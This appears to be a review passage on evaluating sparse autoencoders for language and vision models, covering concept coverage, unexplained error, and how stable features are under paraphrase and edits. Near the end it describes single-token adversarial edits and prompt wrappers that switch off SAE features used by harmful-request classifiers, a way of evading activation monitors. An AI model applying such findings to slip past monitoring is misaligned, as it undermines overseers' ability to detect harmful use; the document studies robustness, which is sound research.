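Board games offer an unusually clear test of concept coverage because the correct state of the board is known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, but probes can read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations, so the models do represent the board.

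The researchers describe each position by yes-or-no properties, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128. They treat each feature as a detector that is "on" when its value exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and compute its F1 for each property:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They define *coverage* as the highest F1 that any single feature reaches for a property, averaged over all properties. They try thresholds from 0 to 90% of a feature's maximum activation and keep the best, which is usually 20% or less.

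Their other metric, *board reconstruction*, can use several features to predict one property. Using 1,000 games, they find every feature that predicts a given property with at least 95% precision. In 1,000 new games, they predict that a property holds whenever any of the features found for it is on. The score is the F1 of the predicted board, averaged over positions.

Suppose the list has only three properties: a knight on f3, a pawn on e4 and a bishop on c4. One feature fires exactly when the knight is there, so its F1 is 1. Two features fire only when the pawn is there, each in a different half of those cases, so each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The best feature for the bishop has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.4. Coverage is (1 + 0.67 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.69.

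In a position with all three pieces, the knight feature and one of the pawn features fire, but no feature is reliable enough to signal the bishop. The predicted board has two of the three pieces and no false ones, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.8. Board reconstruction gives full credit for the pawn, but coverage does not.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
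|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

*Best scores for the positions of pieces, from Karvonen and colleagues. An appendix lists lower SAE scores for chess, 0.41 and 0.67.*

Board reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features detect a combination of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. The best dictionaries therefore contain most of the information about the board, but usually not as one feature per piece and square. This may not be a flaw in the SAE, since a chess model could well represent common formations as single concepts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both metrics depend on what researchers expect to find.

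A coverage of 0.48 also doesn't mean that 48% of the properties have a feature. Nearly half of the properties could have perfect detectors and the rest very poor ones, or every property could have a mediocre one. Counting the properties detected above a minimum F1 would distinguish these cases, though the count would depend on the minimum chosen.

SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on the older measures, loss recovered and L0, but the wider ones did better on the newer metrics, coverage and board reconstruction.

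F1 needs a baseline because even a detector that is always on can score high. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of positions in which the property holds, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), or 0.52 when p is 35%. For the property "the player to move can give check", coverage was 0.54 on the trained chess model and 0.52 on an untrained one, so the SAE's score is almost no evidence of what the model learned. For "the player to move has a queen", the scores were 0.96 and 0.93, probably because the length of the game so far predicts this well.

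For the same reason, Karvonen and colleagues do not count pieces that are still on their starting squares. Counting them would have raised the board reconstruction score from 0.01 to 0.52 in the first layer of the chess model, which contains very little information about the board.

### Boroughs, elements and other known sets

Coverage in a language model can be tested on categories whose members are easy to list, even though there is no full list of concepts to check against. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used such categories to test the SAEs they had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features with the highest values on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would have failed,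 while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just have passed.

Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the widest SAE, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them.

To see which concepts were missing, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often each name occurred in data similar to the SAEs' training data. Common concepts almost always had a feature, and rare ones often did not. Wider SAEs had features for rarer concepts.

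As a rule of thumb, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. The widest SAE had about 12 million live features, so a concept had an even chance if it occurred slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have that chance.

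Dead features matter here because using the nominal width of 34 million would give a predicted threshold nearly three times too low. In this case, dictionary use helps predict concept coverage, but it sets only a rough limit on how many concepts the dictionary can hold.

Peng and colleagues' theory may explain this pattern. If activations are sums of directions from a fixed list, a growing dictionary should recover those directions roughly from most to least prevalent. The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share the features most prevalent in both datasets. It does not specify how large a dictionary would have to be to recover every direction.

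The test has some weaknesses. It would count a borough as missing if the borough's feature ranked sixth or had a description that mentioned only London. The SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a rare concept lacked a feature because the SAE seldom saw it or because Sonnet represents it weakly. A concept can also be represented without its own feature. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

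Later work has looked for versions that need no human judge. *VASAE* (2026) uses the model's own vocabulary as the list. It pairs each feature with the nearest token and keeps the pairs whose alignment exceeds a chosen cutoff. *Vocabulary coverage* is then

number of different tokens with an aligned feature / number of tokens in the vocabulary

This metric takes little computation and gives a definite result for every SAE. However, each feature counts for at most one token, so a dictionary of 16,000 features can cover at most about 6% of a 256,000-token vocabulary. Tokens are also poor stand-ins for concepts. The vocabulary contains word fragments and several spellings of the same word, but no entry for sarcasm or for a bug in a program.

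### What reconstruction leaves out

Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct *dark matter*. Its size may not indicate how many concepts the SAE lacks, because it may not consist entirely of missing features. If it did, wider dictionaries should gradually remove it.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They recorded about 247,000 activations and computed the SAE's error on each, x − x̂. They then looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation itself. If the SAE merely lacked features for certain directions, such a matrix could pick out those directions in x and recover much of the error. What remains is the *nonlinear error*, whose share of the total variance is

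1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

where R² is the share of the variation in x that the sum x̂ + Bx accounts for. Suppose an SAE explains 80% of the variance, and B predicts half of the error. Then 10% of the variance is linear error and 10% is nonlinear.

In the SAEs that Engels and colleagues tested, B predicted between 15% and 72% of the error, typically about half. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear share stayed roughly constant as SAEs with similar L0 became wider. In the example, a wider SAE that explained 85% of the variance would still have about 10% nonlinear error, while its linear error would have shrunk from 10% to 5%. Engels and colleagues conclude that the features a wider SAE would learn must lie in the linear part. Their projections suggest that some linear error would also remain at any width.

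They checked the distinction by training new SAEs on the two kinds of error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well than the other SAE reconstructed the linear error, and its features were harder to explain. This fits the view that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features. But inserting the nonlinear error into the model also raised the prediction loss in proportion to the error's size, as inserting the linear error did.

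Unexplained variance is therefore a bad estimate of how many concepts are missing, and it can be too high or too low. Part of it may never become features in an SAE of this kind, which would make the estimate too high. But the 950 rare concepts in the example at the start of this section account for only 2% of the variance, so an SAE can miss many concepts and still have a very small error. The projections also assume that trends continue beyond the widest available SAEs, and the nonlinear share was not constant in every layer.

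### Dictionaries for rare concepts

A billion-feature dictionary would be very expensive, and someone who cares about one subject doesn't need most of it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) propose training a specialised SAE instead. (They use "dark matter" for rare concepts that have no feature, not for unexplained activation.) They start with a small sample of text on the subject, search a large general collection for similar texts, and continue training an existing SAE on what they find. For physics, they used a sample of about 9,000 tokens to find 13.9 million tokens of web text, then used that text to adapt an SAE for the first Gemma 2B model.

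Coverage of rare concepts can be measured by listing the ten output tokens that each feature most promotes, sorting the tokens in physics papers by frequency, and computing, for each frequency range, the share that appears in at least one feature's list. In one comparison, a specialised SAE covered clearly more of the rare tokens than an SAE trained further on general text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. The method measures only which words a feature makes more likely, so it can't show whether the feature fires when the corresponding concept appears in a text.

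Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so errors on rare examples hardly matter. Their *tilted* loss gives extra weight to the examples with the largest losses:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2. With a tilt of t = 1, the tilted loss is about 3.7, and as t grows it approaches 5, the largest loss. Training with a large t therefore concentrates on the examples the SAE reconstructs worst. In a small test model, this reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, it increased the share of rare tokens among those covered. The features also tended to fire more broadly, so they caught more cases but gave less precise control.

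For a practical test, they used SHIFT to remove the gender bias from a classifier of professors and nurses, and measured its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession:

| SAE | After ablation | After ablation and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to 4,096 features | 78.8% | 88.5% |

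*Worst-group accuracy, from Muhamed and colleagues.*

Specialising the SAE added 12.5 points after ablation alone, but only half a point after the classifier was trained further. Much more of the benefit remained in the narrow dictionaries, where the general SAE probably lacked many of the relevant features. This is useful evidence about adapting an SAE to a type of text, but weaker evidence about rare concepts, because gender is common in biographies and in text generally.

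Comparisons like these also need to account for differences in training data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats coverage and SAE design as separate sources of failure. If a concept is common in one SAE's training data and rare in another's, the first SAE may do better on it regardless of design. The survey also mentions languages and scripts as sources of imbalance. A dictionary trained mainly on English could score poorly on Thai text for this reason alone.

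### Annotated images

Images with detailed labels allow tests closer to the chess metric. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as belly pattern, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute, they looked for the feature whose firing predicted it with the highest F1.

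Because an SAE may split an attribute across several features, Klotz and colleagues also built small groups of features. The procedure picks the best feature, sets aside the images that feature accounts for, and then picks the feature that best matches the rest. It stops after three features in most of the tests, or earlier if another feature would not raise the F1. The group counts as "on" if any of its features fires. This rule suits an attribute that has separate features for separate cases, such as spotted breasts in different species. It can't handle a concept that requires two features at once, as when one feature detects stripes and another detects bellies, although they use that example to motivate the method.

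A wide dictionary has more chances to match an attribute by accident. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same width:

adjusted score = average F1 of the trained SAE − average F1 of an untrained SAE

Groups of features consistently did better than single features, but every SAE did much worse than linear probes trained on the same image representations. The SAEs' features therefore missed much of the information about the attributes that those representations contain.

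A feature could still match an attribute well by responding to something that often appears with it, such as a bird's usual background. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit one attribute at a time, such as changing a plain breast to a spotted one, and measured whether the matching features changed accordingly. Their score, TAPAScore, is the average change in the features for the added attribute minus the average change in the features for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40% of pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. A perfect score on the birds would be 2.

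The two scores sometimes peaked at different widths. In TopK SAEs for the bird images, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, TAPAScore also fell in the widest SAEs of three of the four designs. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate widths.

Templeton and colleagues found better coverage in wider dictionaries, which seems to contradict that advice, but they tested a different kind of concept. A London borough is specific and rare, so a dictionary has to be wide to include it. "Has a spotted breast" is general, and a wide dictionary is likely to split it into narrower features. Width can therefore improve coverage of specific concepts while worsening coverage of general ones. The labels also cover only a few hundred attributes and objects, so features that stand for anything else don't raise a wide SAE's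 score.

*Ontological coverage*, from Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, measures something else despite its name. It uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which WordNet arranges into broader categories. For each feature, the researchers find the classes on which it fires and the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. The score is

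number of classes on which the feature fires / number of classes in that category

A feature that fires on eight of the ten classes in its category scores 0.8. Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 SAE features scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of an equal number of random directions and none of the model's own units. Features in one late layer matched whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

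The comparison with random directions is good evidence that SAEs find some real categories. But 479 is about 0.1% of the 491,520 features tested, and several of them could stand for the same category in different layers. The score also doesn't measure how many categories have a feature, only how completely a feature fills a category. A feature that fires on only one class automatically scores 1, while a whale feature that also fires on one kind of ship scores near zero, because the smallest category containing both is very large.

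In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) instead counted how many concepts each feature matches. They trained SAEs on embeddings (numerical summaries) of satellite images and compared the features with land-cover maps and similar references. A feature counts as aligned with a class, such as cropland, if its value separates pixels of that class from others with an AUC of at least 0.65. In one of the two datasets, 88% of SAE features were aligned with at most one of 20 broad groups of classes, and most of these were aligned with none. The original embeddings in that dataset have 64 numbers per pixel, and a typical one of these numbers was aligned with 12 groups.

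A test that only checks whether each group has an aligned unit could favour the model's original activations, because each of them would count for many groups. It would then reward the mixing of concepts that SAEs are meant to undo. A coverage score is informative only if it requires each feature to be specific to its concept as well as related to it.

### Which concepts to count

Concept coverage is the percentage of concepts on a chosen list that an SAE has features for, so it can change with the list even when the SAE stays the same. Suppose an SAE has features for 60 of the 100 concepts on a list, which gives a coverage of 60%. If probes show that the model represents only 80 of the 100, including all 60 with features, removing the other 20 from the list raises coverage to 75%. Adding 100 common words that all have features then raises it to 89% (160 of 180).

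The list of concepts should at least exclude those that the model doesn't represent. In the chess model, the best SAE's coverage was only 0.38 for forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. But a linear probe reached just 0.68, so the SAE doesn't fully account for the low score. Probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of the 15 kinds of property that Karvonen and colleagues compared.

A linear probe can also mislead. It may miss a concept that the model represents nonlinearly, or appear to find one by combining several other concepts. Prompting the model, as with the London boroughs, shows that it can produce the names, but not that the layer under study represents each borough as a separate concept.

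SAEBench includes what is needed for a limited test of this kind. Ordinary probes can confirm that the model represents the concepts in the suite's sparse probing and first-letter tasks at the chosen layer. If a probe on the activations succeeds and no single feature predicts the labels nearly as well, the dictionary lacks a dedicated feature for that concept, at least as the labels define it. Running the same tasks on two SAEs can also show which has features for more of these concepts.

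These tasks can't show what share of the model's concepts have features. The suite's designers chose them because labelled data existed, so they are not a random sample of what the model represents. Most are also common concepts, such as French text or positive reviews, which Templeton and colleagues' results suggest are the easiest to cover. A dictionary could therefore have a high average score on these tasks and still cover rare concepts very poorly. The 113 datasets in sae-probes cover more concepts, but people chose those too, and even one well-matched feature per dataset would account for under 1% of a dictionary with 16,000 features.

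## Whether features survive small changes to the text

A dictionary can have a feature for a concept that fails to fire on many examples of it, as when the "starts with S" feature did not fire on "short". SAEBench measures such failures only for a few labelled concepts, so it can't show how most features respond to rewording. Other tests take a feature, slightly change a text that activates it, and check whether the feature still fires.

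### New texts on the same pattern

A feature's *sensitivity* is how often it fires on texts relevantly similar to those that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimate it in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by having a language model write the similar texts. For each feature, they collect 15 snippets in which it fires: ten with the highest activations and five sampled at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. Each snippet contains the active token and the ten tokens on either side of it. GPT-4.1-mini reads the snippets, with the active tokens marked, and writes ten new texts that follow the same pattern. If the feature fires on seven of the ten, its estimated sensitivity is 0.7.

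Like intruder detection, the test uses no description of the feature, so a bad description can't lower the score. In early trials, adding automated descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

Tian and colleagues applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 in SAEBench's automated interpretability test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. The interpretability test rarely detects low sensitivity because its random sequences seldom include a text that should activate a rare feature but doesn't.

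Ten texts give only a rough estimate for a single feature. A feature that fires on 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, even if the ten texts were independent. The scores of some of the 82 features are therefore probably too low. The 23 lowest scores are harder to attribute to chance, although in a few cases the new snippets began with the target word, which may have kept the feature from firing.

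A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. As a check, human raters compared 102 texts with real activating snippets, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from the real snippets, compared with 83% of the 24 that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as weakly related or unrelated. The sample is small, and a person may overlook a difference that the language model represents, but most of the failures seem to come from the features rather than the imitations, and absorption is one known cause.

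Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. In Gemma Scope, SAEs with 65,000 features had an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. All seven SAEBench designs showed the same decline, including Matryoshka, which is meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. The decline remained after adjusting for how often features fire. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

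These averages leave out most features of the widest SAEs. Tian and colleagues dropped any feature that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets from 2 million tokens. They also dropped features that failed to fire on more than a tenth of their own snippets without the surrounding text. The two rules removed 51% of the features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. The decline also appeared with looser and stricter cutoffs for the second rule, but the scores still describe mainly common features that need little context. It is unclear how the exclusions affect the size of the decline, because some excluded features may be unreliable while others may legitimately depend on something much earlier in the text.

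### Paraphrases and the TopK cutoff

A generated snippet shares a pattern with the originals but not their full meaning. A paraphrase should keep the full meaning and change only the wording. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, a different group from the one that built RAVEL, used paraphrases to test TopK SAEs. They define the sensitivity of feature i as

Sᵢ = average of P(feature i fires on a paraphrase of x), over the texts x on which it fires

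Suppose a feature fires on two texts, each with two paraphrases. If it fires on both paraphrases of the first text and one paraphrase of the second, its sensitivity is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked by hand that they kept the meaning. Most of the tests used SAEs for GPT-2 Small and concentrated on "rare" features, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k, the number of features that a TopK SAE keeps on each token:

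| Setting varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

*Average sensitivity of rare features, from Huang and colleagues.*

Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered rare-feature sensitivity by about 15 points, while width made almost no difference. The same increase improved reconstruction, reducing squared error from 1.35 to 0.89 at the largest width. Someone who chose k by reconstruction alone would pick the SAE whose rare features are least reliable. Features active at least half the time were hardly affected, with sensitivities above 0.95 in both the smallest and the largest of these SAEs.

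This happens because only the k features with the highest scores are active. A feature's *margin* is its encoder score minus the highest score outside the top k. Suppose k is 3 and the five highest scores are 5.0, 2.0, 1.10, 1.08 and 0.6. The three active features have margins of 3.92, 0.92 and 0.02. If a paraphrase lowers the third feature's score by 0.05, the fourth feature replaces it. The first feature could lose more than half its score and stay active.

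In general, a feature drops out of the top k when the paraphrase reduces its margin by more than the margin itself:

P(feature drops out) = P(change in margin < −margin)

A larger k moves the cutoff further down the ranking, where scores are closer together. Huang and colleagues counted the texts on which the last feature inside the top k scored less than 0.01 above the first one outside. The share of these texts rose from 10% at k = 32 to 54% at k = 128, and did not depend on width.

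They also sorted features into eight equal groups by their margins on the original text. After paraphrasing, 94.1% of the features in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. If paraphrases raised scores as often as they lowered them, a feature right at the cutoff would drop out only about half the time. The much higher figure suggests that such features often passed the cutoff only because of the exact wording.

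These groups probably overstate how well margins predict the loss of an active feature. They contain almost exactly 128 cases for each pair of texts, so they seem to include features that were in the top k but had negative scores, which ReLU had already set to zero. The eight groups imply an AUC of about 0.90 for predicting which features drop out, but the paper reports 0.73 for this layer and 0.75 to 0.85 for six others. Margins still help predict which features will switch off. In a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, where the margin is the distance to the feature's own threshold, 62% of the features nearest the threshold switched off, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away.

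The evidence is also limited. Huang and colleagues trained the SAEs on single-token activations but tested them on activations averaged over a whole text of up to 64 tokens, which the model itself does not compute. About three quarters of the live features in the main SAE were too rare even for the "rare" group, so the averaged results exclude them.

A larger k may lower the average survival rate without making any particular feature less reliable. It lets in weaker activations, which are the first to disappear when the text changes, so the average falls even if strong activations survive as often as before. Comparing the same features at the same activation strengths across values of k would show how much of the decline comes from these weaker activations.

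### Repairing the ranking

Huang and colleagues used the diagnosis to change the training. Their *rank stabilization* adds a penalty for each feature that is active on a text but doesn't score clearly above the cutoff on its paraphrase:

penalty = λ × average of max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

Here aᵢ(x′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase, B(x′) is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff, γ is the margin by which the feature's score should exceed B(x′), and λ is the weight of the penalty. With γ = 0.01 and B(x′) = 1.08, a feature that scores 1.10 adds no penalty, while one that scores 1.05 adds 0.04 before weighting.

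| Training | Rare-feature sensitivity | Squared error | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Larger gap at the cutoff | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Same active features on both texts | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Rank stabilization | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

*Results for SAEs with 12,288 features and k = 128, from Huang and colleagues.*

Forcing a larger gap at the cutoff worsened all the results, although it halved the share of texts with a very small gap. Rank stabilization left that share unchanged but kept more of the right features above the cutoff. Because the researchers had chosen its settings on these same text pairs, they repeated the test on 1,712 new pairs. Rank stabilization raised sensitivity on the new pairs from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 points. The ordinary SAEs scored 12 points lower on the new pairs than on the old ones, so the choice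 of texts affected the score more than rank stabilization did.

Another check, against paraphrases of unrelated texts, makes the gain look less useful. Before the repair, rare features that fired on a text also fired on 69.0% of its paraphrases and on 45.2% of paraphrases of other texts. Afterwards, these figures were 75.5% and 50.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came with a general increase in firing, and the gap between the two rates grew by only one point. The repair also did little for other models, with a change of +1.7 points on a Qwen model and −0.8 on Gemma 2 9B.

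The findings on width and k seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who found that greater width lowered sensitivity and a higher L0 raised it. This is probably partly because the two tests count different activations. Tian and colleagues build their new texts mostly from a feature's strongest activations, which are usually far above any cutoff. Letting more features be active then makes it easier for the feature to fire on the new texts. Huang and colleagues count every activation on the original text, so a larger k adds many weak activations that a paraphrase can easily remove, which can lower the score.

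The two groups also studied SAEs of very different sizes. The widest GPT-2 SAE had about 12,000 features, while the narrowest Gemma Scope SAE in the other comparison had 65,000. When Huang and colleagues widened an SAE for Gemma 2 9B from 16,384 to 65,536 features at a fixed k of 64, rare-feature sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647. Width may matter mainly in larger SAEs.

### One chosen token

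Averages over ordinary rewordings don't show what happens when someone picks the wording on purpose. That case matters if a developer uses SAE features to detect harmful requests, because users may try to avoid detection. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore define robustness by the worst case. For a text x with feature values z, they look for

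the largest d(z, z′) over all texts x′ within ε edits of x

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token, and z′ holds the feature values for the edited text. The smaller this largest change, the more robust the SAE. For the whole set of active features, the change is

d(z, z′) = 1 − overlap ratio

overlap ratio = (number of features in the top k for both texts) / k

Suppose k is 5 and the strongest features are 3, 17, 42, 90 and 256 on the original text, and 3, 42, 77, 301 and 512 on the edited text. Two of the five are the same, so the overlap ratio is 0.4 and the change is 0.6. For a single feature, the test is whether the edit switches it on or off.

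Li and colleagues tested JumpReLU SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and a TopK SAE for Llama 3 8B on four kinds of short text, including news headlines and film reviews. They added "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the features at the last token, where the model's activations should reflect what the text is about. They allowed only one token to change in each test, repeated the test for each position in the text and averaged the results.

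A single token chosen to do the most damage cut the overlap between a text's features and those of the original to about 20 to 30%. Unrelated texts in the same experiments had overlaps below 30% or 35%, depending on the model, so by this measure one token could make a text's features about as different from the original's as those of an unrelated text. A well-chosen token could also switch off about 90% of the individual features selected for the test. No search can try every edit, so the true worst case may be worse.

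Ordinary edits changed the features less. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym, and these kept 66 to 73% of the strongest features on average. None of the five features most active on the original text switched off, but the 66 to 73% overlap also covers much weaker features.

A feature's distance from the cutoff can explain both results. The strongest features are far above it and stay active when a synonym is substituted, while the weakest are replaced by others of similar strength. The overlap ratio counts both kinds equally. Suppose four features have values of 6, 3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an edit replaces the two weakest with two others of the same strength. The overlap ratio falls to 0.5, although the two features that remain account for 97% of the total activation. A low ratio is therefore alarming if a monitor depends on weak features, but not necessarily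 if it depends on the few strongest. The attack is more serious than the synonym test because it could switch off strong features too.

### Edit distance and meaning

Li and colleagues want to know whether features change when meaning hardly does, but they can't measure meaning directly. They count edits instead, and assume that the two are proportional within limits:

L₁ × edits ≤ difference in meaning ≤ L₂ × edits

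L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. They justify this by observing that small changes to a text usually cause only gradual shifts in meaning.

Many small edits change the meaning of a text a lot. Changing "the bridge is safe" to "the bridge is unsafe" takes one edit and reverses the meaning, so a good SAE should activate different features for the two sentences. The right-hand inequality allows such cases. If differences in meaning have any upper limit, L₂ can be set large enough to cover the biggest one, and the inequality then holds for every pair of texts. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a one-token edit changes the meaning only slightly. This weakens the worst-case result more than the synonym result, because the most damaging token need not fit the sentence or preserve its meaning.

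The left-hand inequality fails in the opposite case, where two texts differ in many tokens but mean the same thing. Serbian is an unusually clean example because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared 30 sentences in both scripts across five Gemma 3 models. The two versions of each sentence had no tokens in common, so their edit distance was the maximum possible even though their meaning was identical.

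Karne used the *Jaccard index* to measure how similar two sets of active features are. The index is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The two versions of a sentence scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Paraphrases in the same script scored about 0.54, so paraphrasing changed the active features slightly more than replacing every token did.

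A Jaccard index is stricter than an overlap ratio. In the example with two shared features out of five in each set, it is 2/8 = 0.25 instead of 0.4. When both sets have the same size, an index of 0.58 corresponds to an overlap ratio of about 0.73, and the 0.28 for unrelated sentences corresponds to about 0.44. Because unrelated sentences can share a large part of their active features, both measures are hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated sentences.

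Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used a larger set of 300 sentences and had native speakers check each paraphrase for meaning and naturalness. The features of English sentences and their paraphrases had an average Jaccard index of 0.63 across the layers of Gemma 3 27B, equivalent to an overlap ratio of roughly 0.77. Rewording a whole sentence seems to have changed the features no more than replacing a single word did in Li and colleagues' synonym test. The models, SAEs and texts differ too much for an exact comparison, but this result also suggests that the number of edits is a poor guide to how much features should change. Checking the meaning of each edited text, as both Karne and Huang's team did, avoids relying on that number.

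### A change in the model or a failure of the SAE

An edit that preserves the meaning for a human reader may still change how the language model processes the text. An SAE takes only the model's activations as input, so if a feature switches off after the edit, the SAE has failed only if those activations still represent the concept. Otherwise, zero is the correct value. Because the feature's value is zero in both cases, a test also has to check whether the model's activations still represent the concept.

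If a feature stops firing after a small edit to the text, either the model's activations no longer represent the concept or the SAE fails to detect it in them. Using a better SAE, or monitoring the activations with an ordinary probe, would address only the second problem. The usual check is to train a probe for the concept on the original texts and apply it to the edited ones. If the probe still detects the concept and the feature doesn't, the problem is in the SAE.

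Li and colleagues ran a version of this check by training probes on the models' activations to recognise one broad property of each kind of text, such as whether a headline is about business or a review is positive. After the one-token attacks, the share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by 2.3 points or less in 11 of 12 comparisons. The researchers conclude that the attacks don't substantially alter the models' internal representations.

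The probes don't quite support that conclusion. Each one tests a single broad property, while the overlap ratio covers every strong feature. The activations might still represent that a headline is about business but no longer represent the company or the event, in which case many features should change. A fairer comparison would test the same concept in both the activations and the SAE's features, for example by training a second probe on the features and applying both probes to the edited texts. If the second probe failed much more often than the first, the problem would clearly lie in the SAE.

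*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) studies whether a model represents that a question can be answered from a given passage, and includes a small test of changes to the prompt template. Five variations of the template made little difference to either a probe on the activations or the SAE features for this concept. Features can therefore be stable under small changes of format, at least when they detect the concept well and the changes are not adversarial.

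Other changes to a prompt have larger effects. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied six kinds of change to 1,000 prompts and compared 27 SAEs for eight language models. They selected features whose values moved in the same direction in at least four of five variants of a prompt, and averaged the size of these movements. In all 27 SAEs, adding context or a wrapper around the request changed feature values more than changing punctuation or individual words. The selected features moved in the expected direction on about 95% of new variants, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features.

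Mei and Ma trained classifiers on SAE features from one Gemma and one Llama model to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Small changes to the text flipped 4.2 to 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions, depending on the kind of change, although AUC stayed above 0.90. A few features caused most of the errors. The classifiers used 415 and 862 features, but restoring about 20 of them to their original values inside the classifier corrected roughly 72% of the wrong decisions.

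The classifier's decision was most likely to flip on prompts it had only narrowly classified correctly, just as features with small TopK margins are the most likely to change. But because the classifier uses only SAE features, its errors don't show whether the SAE caused them. A sentence added before the request changes the model's context, so its activations should change to some extent. A classifier trained on the model's activations for the same prompts might flip just as often.

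*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) keeps the SAE and the text fixed and changes only the model, by quantizing it (storing its weights with less precision to save memory). Differences in the features must then come from the model's activations, not from differences in SAE training. Because the text stays the same, this design can't show how the features change when the wording does.

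### Superposition and attacks on the model

Some of the fragility may come from superposition in the model itself, because small amounts of interference between concepts can add up. Suppose the direction for a concept has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each of 20 others. If an attacker can shift the activation by 0.5 along each of those 20 directions without the shifts cancelling out, the reading for the concept changes by 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1, even though no single shift is large. If this hypothesis is right, training a model to resist attacks should reduce superposition.

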